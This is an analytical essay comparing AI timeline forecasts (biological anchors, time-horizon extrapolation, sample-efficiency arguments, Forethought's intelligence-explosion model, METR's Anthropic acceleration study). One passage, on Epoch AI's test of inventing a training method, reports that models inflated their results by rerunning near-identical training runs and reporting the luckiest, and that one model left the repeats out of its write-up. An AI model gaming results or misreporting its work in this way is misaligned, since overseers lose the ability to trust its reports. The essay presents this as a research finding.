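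### Biological anchors

Cotra wanted to date transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a network to match a human brain, then worked out when someone could afford it. Her main scenarios use a calculation of this form:

C = F × H × N, with N = K·P^α

C is the computation needed for training, and F is the computation the model uses per second of experience. N is the number of samples, H is the length of each sample in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K and α come from machine-learning experiments. Because α is about 0.8, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many samples.

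H, Cotra's "effective horizon length", is how long a model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Predicting the next word gives feedback in about a second. If a model could learn a skill only from the results of month-long projects, H would be 2.6 million seconds, and training on the same number of samples would take 2.6 million times as much computation. Cotra didn't know which kind of skill transformative AI would need, so she spread her probability over horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

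These differences change the forecast date less than one might expect, because effective compute (computation multiplied by software efficiency) grows exponentially. A horizon a million times longer delays the forecast date by six years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or by 20 years if it doubles each year. Halving the number of samples needed brings the date forward by one doubling time.

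This equation accounts for samples only through the computation they require. The method therefore assumes that anyone with enough chips can also get enough samples, which was roughly true of next-word prediction in 2020 but is not true of month-long projects.

The report's median was 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI could be transformative without first learning to learn new tasks efficiently. That made the short horizons, and the smaller training runs they imply, more plausible.

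Related models now give earlier dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which adds the effect of AI on AI research, predicted AGI in 2040 when he built it. With newer data, its medians fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s because computation and algorithms improved faster than he had assumed. Epoch AI's GATE model gives 2034.

### Erdil's case against extrapolation

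*What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), by Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, also draws on the brain to argue against forecasting from current abilities. Erdil points out that the researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do left out question answering, programming and mathematics, so anyone who extrapolated from it would have missed most of what mattered by 2025. He thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024 by estimating that AI would add 0.7% to output over ten years. That may be a fair figure for better versions of the language models of the time, but it leaves out everything those models couldn't yet do.

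For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil starts from what the brain needs. Four things should be enough to build a network that does any mental task a person can do:

1. about 10¹⁵ operations a second while it runs
2. about 10²⁴ operations of training, which is that rate kept up for 30 years
3. a training algorithm of well under 100 megabytes, which evolution found with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations
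4. as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.

In this argument, developers already have everything they need to build human-level AI except an algorithm that can learn to do as much as a person from the amount of data a person gets.

Erdil has no direct way to estimate how much searching it will take to find one, so he assumes the answer is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude between the field's total computation so far (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations) and 10⁴⁵. The field's total should grow about 1,000-fold by 2030, which covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude and gives a 16–20% chance of finding one by then. Halving this to allow for errors in the model leaves about 10%.

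The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If 10³⁵ operations were certain to be enough, the same calculation would give 33–60% before halving. Erdil also thinks 10% is too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation and spread the cost of training over every copy of the model. He expects the first human-level systems to work that way.

He still considers extrapolation the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do a little. That seems sensible, but a forecaster has to decide which tasks qualify, and AI research contains some that do and some that don't.

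### Extrapolating competence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then all of AI research during 2027. Its current model forecasts a series of milestones:

- An automated coder is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher can replace all the human researchers as well. This takes research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results.
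- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work.

The December 2025 version dated the automated coder by extending METR's time horizons. In the simplest extrapolation, the horizon doubles at a fixed interval d:

h(t) = h₀·2^(t/d)

Going from one hour to a work year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, or 44 months if each takes four months. The project's forecasters prefer a curve that steepens, because an AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the same 11 would take 27 months, and infinitely many would take 40. (In the model itself, what shrinks is the effective compute needed for each doubling, not the number of months.) With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's best-known forecaster, switching from the plain exponential to the steepening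 curve moved the forecast for an automated coder from 2034 to 2029.

The model then simulates how growth in computation, human labour and AI assistance changes the pace of progress. It has no term for data, so it implicitly treats data as improving in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland, another of its authors, adjusted for this by hand when he moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to cover unknown faults in the model and possible shortages of data. Slow learning therefore accounts for at most a year and a half of his forecast.

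Kokotajlo thought data efficiency and continual learning were the two especially plausible limitations of current AI, and said he wouldn't be surprised if the field had come only a small part of the way to human level. But he doubted that automating AI research required either, because a developer could train on far more environments and pool what thousands of deployed agents had learned.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had grown faster than either expected. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one year.

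By August the forecasters had a measure they liked better, coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The AI Futures Project describes a simple version with three inputs. If u₀ is the uplift today, u* is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

t = d × log₂((u* − 1)/(u₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. Those estimates put the milestone 21 months away, in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would move it to November 2027. Most of the uncertainty is in today's uplift. Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low. Starting from 1.04 would postpone the automated coder to 2030.

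A measurement of uplift already reflects some of the effect of slow learning, because an agent that has to relearn a codebase every day saves its user less time. This makes it a better guide than a benchmark. But it covers coding, where training data is most plentiful, so it can't show how much slow learning would reduce uplift in other fields.

### The November revisions

On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

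| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research work that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

All the project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

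Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought many people were belatedly reacting to things the companies had been reporting for months. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

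A more basic criticism comes from Tadepalli (2026), who accepts in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that the METR report is evidence about the automation of AI research. But people with long timelines mostly dispute the step from there to an AI that beats experts in every field, because that step may depend on collecting data outside AI research. METR didn't study it, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that more computation for experiments explains part of Anthropic's speed-up.

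If that is right, the two variables apply to different milestones. Competence at coding and research determines when the superhuman researcher arrives. What happens after that depends on how much data the remaining tasks need and whether the researcher can reduce that amount.

### Arguments from inefficiency

For a long time, Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument that slow learning means long timelines. His June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast drew on more than a hundred hours of trying to get language models to help produce his show. He rated them about five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts, and he had no way to make them improve. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next one written notes. His human editors had become very good because they noticed small things themselves and remembered them.

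Patel therefore disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who thought white-collar work would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because companies could collect data on each job. Patel put the share of white-collar jobs that would disappear in that case at under a quarter. He gave two dates at which he would take an even bet:

- By 2028, AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week.
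- By 2032, AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar role.

He also expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, when developers could no longer quadruple their training compute every year.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* uses AI companies' own spending as evidence against short timelines. If models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in training them to use Excel beforehand, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. A company that expected to automate its own researchers soon also wouldn't need to teach a model to make a consultant's slides. Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

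The argument from spending is weaker than it looks. A company that expects to automate research in three years still needs customers until then, and customers will pay for spreadsheet skills. Its purchases show what is profitable now, which is compatible with almost any timeline.

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, has argued for much longer timelines than Patel's. In Bouchard's view, human-like data efficiency, generalisation beyond the training data and continual learning are unsolved research problems that larger training runs don't solve. Nobody can predict when a scientific breakthrough will happen, so rising benchmark scores give little information about when AGI will arrive. Like Chollet, Bouchard distinguishes a large stock of fixed skills from general intelligence.

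Critics usually accept most of this but deny that it delays automation. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote in a comment on Patel's June essay that AI would probably overcome poor sample efficiency with "a bunch of tricks", such as teaching a skill once and sharing it with every copy. He expected AI research to be fully automated before AI matched the best humans at learning on the job.

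Greenblatt supported that ordering with a calculation. A human lifetime of thinking takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, and companies would soon run training jobs of 10²⁷, or about 3,300 lifetimes. An AI that learned as much as a person from the same data and computation would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. So if there is a period when AI is roughly as useful as a human researcher, it will probably still learn less efficiently than one during that period. The calculation doesn't apply if efficient learning needs much more computation per example than the brain uses, as it does for ensembles trained on fixed text.

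Bouchard's argument still holds despite this reply if the question is when AI will be generally intelligent in Chollet's sense. It is much weaker as a forecast of when AI will change the world or become dangerous, because it doesn't show that AI must learn efficiently to do either.

### Why Patel changed his mind

On 13 November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected superintelligence by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier that year he would have said "at least the better part of a decade".

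In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models' weak learning limits how useful they are, observing that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he has changed his view of AI research. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover the algorithm for AGI. He now thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics at which AI excels, because researchers can check most improvements against a number, such as a model's loss on text it hasn't seen. They can even score fast learning this way, for instance by measuring how quickly a system masters a new video game.

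Patel's revision shows how loosely sample efficiency and timelines are connected. He moved his forecast by years while keeping nearly the same opinion of how well current models learn. He dropped the assumption that only a sample-efficient learner could invent another one.

### A task with a thousand examples

A simple example shows when the choice of variable matters. Suppose a task needs a million examples with today's methods and only 1,000 exist. If the number needed falls by a factor of g each year and nobody collects more examples, AI will be able to learn the task after

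t = log(needed/available) / log(g) years.

| Examples that exist | Need falls tenfold a year | Need halves every year | Efficiency improves 12% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | now | now | now |
| 100,000 | 1 year | 3.3 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 10 years | 61 years |
| 10 | 5 years | 17 years | 102 years |

The last column uses a rate close to the one estimated earlier for pretraining on fixed text. Few people think that rate will last that long, but the column shows how much timelines depend on improvement speeding up.

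For the task with ten million records, forecasters who track sample efficiency and forecasters who track deployed competence will both say that AI will soon have the ability. Developers can train a model on the records this year and its scores will rise. A better learning algorithm would only make the training cheaper.

For the task with 1,000 records, the two forecasts can be a decade apart. A forecaster who watches AI master one similar-looking task after another may expect it to master this one in a year or two. But if the amount of data AI needs only halves each year, it won't master the task until late 2036. The forecaster couldn't see this delay in the scores on the other tasks, because those tasks have enough data.

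The stock of examples can grow too. At $100 each, the missing 999,000 would cost about $100 million, which a developer could recover if enough customers wanted the skill. If the stock doubled every year while the number needed halved, the wait would drop from ten years to five. But developers can't commission more records of rare events, such as the failure of a large bank. The number needed can also drop suddenly when a model has practised on related tasks, as may have happened with ARC-AGI-3.

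Kokotajlo expects AI's data inefficiency to "melt away" once research is automated, which corresponds to a change in g. Suppose the number of examples a task needs halves each year for two years, and automated researchers then cut it tenfold a year. The task needs 250,000 examples after two years, and AI can do it 2.4 years later, or 4.4 years from the start. Under that assumption, AI's competence at AI research largely determines when it can do a task that has hardly any data of its own.

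### How the forecasts have done

Forecasters in both camps made predictions that 2025 and 2026 can test.

| Prediction | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 is a real possibility (Greenblatt) | early 2025 | GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Progress will follow the *AI 2027* scenario | April 2025 | about 65% of that pace by February 2026, 70–90% by August |
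| AI will match human learning on the job in 2032, not sooner, at even odds (Patel) | June 2025 | not yet due; AI still couldn't do so in November 2026 |
| Progress will probably slow within a year or two (Kokotajlo) | December 2025 | no slowdown by November 2026 |
| A 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 (Cotra) | January 2026 | about a work week by November |
| A 50% time horizon of over 100 hours at the end of 2026 (Cotra) | March 2026 | about a work week by November |
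| Less than a 4% chance that AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November (Kokotajlo's settings) | August 2026 | METR's report implies about 1.7-fold |

The forecasts based on deployed competence predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning would produce a jump in performance, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. There was no jump, though the doubling time of METR's time horizon shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) also found that measured progress was slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted, but most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

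In 2026, by contrast, most of the errors were underestimates. Within two months of her January forecast, Cotra, who now works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why it already looked too low. Her revised guess of more than 100 hours now looks too high, although METR's November figure is uncertain.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have shifted by years. With Lifland's settings, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, in January 2027. The December 2025 model moved this to December 2031. The largest reason, accounting for about two years, was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. By November 2026, this speedup was the quantity the new model had most clearly underestimated. In August, the forecasters had been somewhat reassured that time horizons, uplift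 and revenue all gave similar dates. This agreement proved little because the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they changed their forecasts three months later.

METR's estimate is rough. A true speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold would not have surprised METR, so some of the apparent error in the August forecast may not be real.

Patel was right that commercial agents would still learn little on the job, and that usefulness would lag behind impressive results, at least outside software. His conclusion about timelines held up less well, and he has withdrawn it. The slowdown forecast in December also rested partly on the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, because Kokotajlo thought companies would run out of room to scale it up. Instead, METR's time horizon has kept doubling faster.

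Erdil's warning against extrapolation seems right for abilities that started near zero. No trend line drawn in March would have predicted the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores. He also predicted that AI would master scientific reasoning earlier than most economists assumed, and before physical skills, because evolution has had little time to give people efficient algorithms for it. AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics, while Erdil doesn't expect robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed until 2027.

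Bouchard's argument is harder to evaluate. It doesn't cover how fast scores will rise on tasks with plenty of data, so the progress of 2026 doesn't contradict it. Because two years of rapid progress can't count as evidence against it, the argument is also of limited use to someone who has to plan for the next two years.

Forecasts have tended to be too cautious in areas where training samples cost very little to generate, such as mathematics and easy-to-check programming tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks seem to be about 20 times longer than on METR's suite; its author had expected a factor of four. A developer can generate as many training samples for those tasks as it can pay for. AI has improved much less than its benchmark scores would suggest on jobs where experience is scarce and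 feedback is slow, such as Patel's video editing.

Forecasts of broad competence have fared worse than forecasts of coding. Anthropic predicted what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. Early 2027 is now weeks away, and even Lifland and colleagues give at most roughly even odds that AI will beat experts in every field by the end of that year.

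## Whether slow learners can invent a fast one

Patel changed his forecast because he stopped believing that only an efficient learner could invent another. The fullest case that inefficient learners could do it too is a September 2026 analysis by Forethought, a research group. In its account, AI systems that need enormous amounts of data come to match human researchers at AI research. They then improve AI software faster and faster inside a data centre, and discover an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. AI uses that algorithm to learn the economy's other jobs from about as much data as a person needs, or less.

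Forethought looks for data shortages that could break this chain. A developer may need more of the data it already has (quantity), examples of the same skills at a higher standard (quality), or examples of skills its data doesn't show at all (coverage).

### Reaching parity with human researchers

The explosion starts at what Forethought calls AI-human parity. A company reaches it when its AIs, working without people, could make a year's worth of research progress as fast as its human researchers could without any AI developed after 2020.

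Forethought accepts that data shortages could delay this milestone, though it studied this phase least. Developers have plenty of code to train on but little data that shows good research taste. Skills learned through reinforcement learning also still seem to carry over poorly from one kind of task to another. If that continues, developers may have to collect data separately for most parts of a researcher's job, by recording researchers' screens or building practice environments.

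One objection is that some parts of AI research produce hardly any data, so AI would need to learn as efficiently as people to automate them. Forethought answers that parity depends on total output, and that in practice people would keep doing those parts. Without people, it argues, AI would rely on constant testing and very long reasoning, and its advantages elsewhere would make up for the slowdown.

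Forethought guesses that at parity, people and AI together would supply about ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour and computation for experiments matter equally, software progress would speed up by the square root of ten, or about threefold. Overall AI progress would roughly double, because part of it comes from larger training runs rather than software. Anthropic may already have reached that rate, as described below.

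### The paradigm tax

AI would match human researchers by training on a vast amount of human writing about current techniques. Models learn how the transformer works from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and codebases, and hardly at all from the original paper. When AI invents a successor to the transformer, there will be no such body of writing about it. A system that matched human researchers on existing techniques could therefore fall below them on techniques it invented itself. The same applies to new programming languages and new ways of organising research.

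Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". AI can write up each discovery for the next model to train on, but a handful of papers won't teach much to a model that needs thousands of varied examples. Developers could address this by having AI generate those examples or by improving how models learn from their input. They could also avoid the problem by passing over promising techniques, but that would slow progress in a different way.

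Current models make good use of clear explanations. In the ARC-AGI-3 games described earlier, notes from a stronger model raised a small model's score from 37 to 96. If a short account of a new training method worked as well, slow learning would be only a small handicap. But the result may not carry over, because a training method can go wrong in far more ways than a grid game has rules.

Forethought expects AI's disadvantage to reverse eventually. Human researchers also have to learn new techniques, and none of them has long experience with a method that was just invented. AI could read everything written about the method and practise it with thousands of copies running at once.

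### The ceiling on human data

Data quality has improved partly because developers could draw on skills people already had. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Other firms build practice environments in which an AI model must recreate a complex piece of real software.

These methods work up to the level of the best human experts. To surpass them, AI would have to think at length to produce demonstrations better than any it had seen, or design environments that teach it to write better software than anyone has written. Forethought thinks this is harder but possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer are easier than solving it. Experts already build environments for tasks they could not do themselves.

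If much of the measured "algorithmic progress" of recent years came from better data, as Patel and Han's experiment suggests, forecasts that extend the trend past the ceiling on data quality are too fast. Forethought says this applies to its own published forecasts. It adds that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, so if software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

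### Why slower steps can still speed up

Forethought mainly claims that these data requirements lengthen every step of the intelligence explosion by about the same proportion. Suppose that without them, going from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months, and going from there to superintelligence would take one. With them, the steps might take six months and six weeks, so the second would still be much shorter than the first.

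A simple model shows what this depends on. Let S be the quality of AI software and R the total research done so far, with

S = R^r.

The exponent r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research doubles. Once AI does the research, R grows at a rate of S/k, where k is the handicap from missing data. Solving for the time each doubling of S takes gives

(time for one doubling) / (time for the doubling before) = 2^(1/r − 1).

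The handicap k makes every doubling take longer by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio of one doubling time to the next. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before.

The result fails if the handicap k keeps growing fast enough. With r at 1.5, growth of more than 26% with each doubling would make later steps longer than earlier ones. Forethought argues that k won't keep growing, because every new paradigm starts without a human-written corpus. But a second or third AI-invented paradigm might also be further from anything humans have written, and so harder to learn than the first. A better learning algorithm, though, would shrink k. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion, but this is a judgement, not a model output.

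Forethought worries less about the amount of data, which researchers can reuse in every experiment, than about new algorithms that help only when models train with more computation. By definition, the stock of chips hardly grows during a software intelligence explosion. If half of past progress came from such algorithms, r would fall by half, from 1.5 to 0.75 in the example. Each doubling would then take 26% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion.

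Forethought sets this aside because it is a shortage of computation rather than data, but it may still be the weakest point in the larger argument. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale. Their experiments were small, but their 88% is well above the half that Forethought assumes.

### Whether an efficient algorithm would transfer

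During the explosion, AI would train mainly on AI research and similar digital work, so it would still know little about most jobs. Forethought expects it to learn them quickly because it would by then learn at least as efficiently as a person. It sees several ways to get there:

- better algorithms for training from scratch
- in-context learning that builds up internal "thoughts" instead of a list of words
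- synthetic practice based on a little real data
- a parallel search for entirely new approaches, if deep learning can't get there.

Sceptics doubt that a learning algorithm developed on virtual tasks would work in the real world, because trained networks generalise badly. Forethought replies that this confuses a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both. The transformer came from language processing and also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use that ability to do string theory. AI companies could do better than evolution because they could test for transfer directly, for example by developing a method on coding and mathematics and then checking whether it also learns World of Warcraft or obscure government software.

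The distinction is right, but most of these examples don't show *efficient* learning carrying over. AlphaZero needed tens of millions of practice games, and transformers usually need a large dataset in each new field. EfficientZero V2 learns efficiently, but it never scored in the Atari game Freeway. The human brain is the one clear case of an algorithm that learns efficiently across very different fields. It proves that such an algorithm can exist, but it gives little evidence about how easily AI could find one by experimenting on digital tasks.

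AI would also need some data from each job. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people per job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would get about 300 years of experience in four months. If a person needs a year to learn the job, that would be enough even for a learner that needs 300 times as much experience. But the recordings would not capture both a decision and its results if the results took longer than four months to appear. For skills specific to one role, AI would have to shadow the one person in that role.

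Forethought is more worried that companies won't share their data. In its example, one firm sells bread, one butter and one cheese, and each earns $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the firm that held out gets $4 because the others now need it, leaving them with $1 between them, half what they earned before. If all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would have done better by holding out.

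Companies could instead let AI train on their data only for their own use, and competition would push reluctant companies to follow. Overall, Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research won't quickly produce AI that is good at everything, because a system needs practice to get good at most things and the practice data often doesn't exist. A hundredfold gain in sample efficiency doesn't help if there are no relevant records to learn from.

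Code is unusual because the text people write is the work itself. For most jobs, the available text describes the work or gives advice about it. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. A model can write convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion and still play it badly. No public archive records, step by step, how people closed a funding round or negotiated with an armed group.

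Reed thinks simulation doesn't help much, because researchers inside a data centre can't tell whether their practice tasks resemble real ones. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. An isolated AI would therefore improve its scores without improving at the work. The "Goodhart" in the title refers to the economist's rule that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Some information can't be simulated at all, since nobody knows what customers will choose until someone offers them the product.

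The point about missing records doesn't by itself defeat Forethought's argument. A new employee also starts with no record of the job and learns by doing it. An AI that learned as well as a person could do the same and share what it learned with every copy. Reed would call that deployment, and he accepts that deployment eventually leads to superintelligence. So the disagreement is partly about how long this would take. Forethought allows about a year for most work, while Reed expects a long and expensive process.

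Reed also doubts that automated researchers could tell a good continual-learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on, which evolution had. Forethought's proposal to test each method on unfamiliar software partly answers this objection. Learning a new game takes minutes and the computer keeps the score, so AI can run that test millions of times. It takes far longer to find out whether a method keeps improving over a year in an office without losing old skills. An explosion might therefore produce AI that is excellent at learning games and software well before it produces AI that is good at learning on the job.

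### Whether research taste needs efficient learning

A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that researchers need taste to choose what to try, and that they have to keep updating it from a few new results as the field moves. If so, AI may need roughly human sample efficiency before its research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. AI that learns slowly would then have to become sample-efficient without the help of that acceleration.

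How much this matters depends on how much it costs to test a research idea. Patel thinks researchers can measure most improvements numerically, and on small models they can do so cheaply. An AI with mediocre research judgment could then try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work. But if many valuable ideas help only at large scale, researchers who rely on small experiments will reject some of the best ones. Full-size training runs are rare and expensive, so a researcher who can learn a lot from each one will have an advantage in choosing what to try next.

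Forethought's reply about parts of research with little data applies here too, since people could supply the research taste while AI does the rest. That division of work would be enough to start an acceleration. It would help less as AI sped up, because people would have to judge more ideas each week, involving techniques they had not had time to learn.

### A direct test of inventing a learning method

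Epoch AI has tested something close to the crucial step. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which a model must invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper it has never seen.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced the human technique, SDPO, which is itself a way to learn more from each trial. It uses feedback that ordinary reinforcement learning ignores, such as the error message from a failed program. It works much like the context distillation described earlier, with the feedback in place of the document, and it gives a training signal at every token.

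Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method as a baseline, 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, run the experiments and decide when to stop. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Most of Sol's idea also seemed to come from earlier methods it already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve results.

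Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting the luckiest ones. Fable 5 described the repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left them out of its write-up. A person would therefore have to check everything the models reported, which removes part of the benefit of automation. The problem is worse for an intelligence explosion without people, because the next round of research would build on the inflated results.

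Newer models did better, but the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still fell short of the published result.

That last experiment comes closest to measuring the paradigm tax. The model had a full description of a new technique, but none of the tutorials and worked code that exist for an old one, and it could not get the full benefit. The experiment can't show whether the cause was poor understanding or poor experimental work.

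The test covers one successful technique. Most human research ideas fail, so 15% of a published breakthrough could be a respectable result for a single project. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have. Still, the result shows that mid-2026 models, working alone, could not reliably improve the way models learn.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a second study relevant to parity, tested whether agents can match researchers on questions without a ready-made score. It describes two case studies, each built on the main question of an unpublished paper. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computation. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the work and rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they are consistent with the idea that AI lacks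 research judgement more than engineering skill.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing around fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

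| Analysis | Recent rate relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9× (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4× |
| A one-off jump, then a steeper trend (dprkay) | 1.63× after the jump |

METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The last row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post that redraws METR's chart. dprkay suspects that scores jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new top tier of model, and then rose somewhat faster than before. A single larger model could cause such a jump, so it might not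 happen again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a jump with no change in the trend, but that the unreleased models on METR's chart don't fit that pattern.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It is much less certain of its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, because the evidence could help other developers.

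A twofold acceleration would imply a very large effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that training computation hasn't sped up, so software must be improving two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Several months of faster progress have also used up the easier ideas, which raises her estimate to around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

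Cotra's figures, ten times the labour and twice the progress, are nearly the same as Forethought's for parity. But Bot Mutiny also reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". If both findings are right, AI can double the pace of progress while people still do the work it is worst at. That supports Forethought's claim that slow learners can accelerate research, but it also means that a twofold speed-up doesn't prove parity.

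The assessment provides much less evidence about whether those slow learners will invent a fast one. The index measures performance on well-specified tasks, and Anthropic could improve that performance with better data, more practice environments or more efficient use of chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. No published figure shows whether Anthropic's newer models need fewer examples to learn something new.

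### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's own progress in October, according to the news site Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment. FutureSearch notes that Argon's model card lists the company's thresholds for both automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

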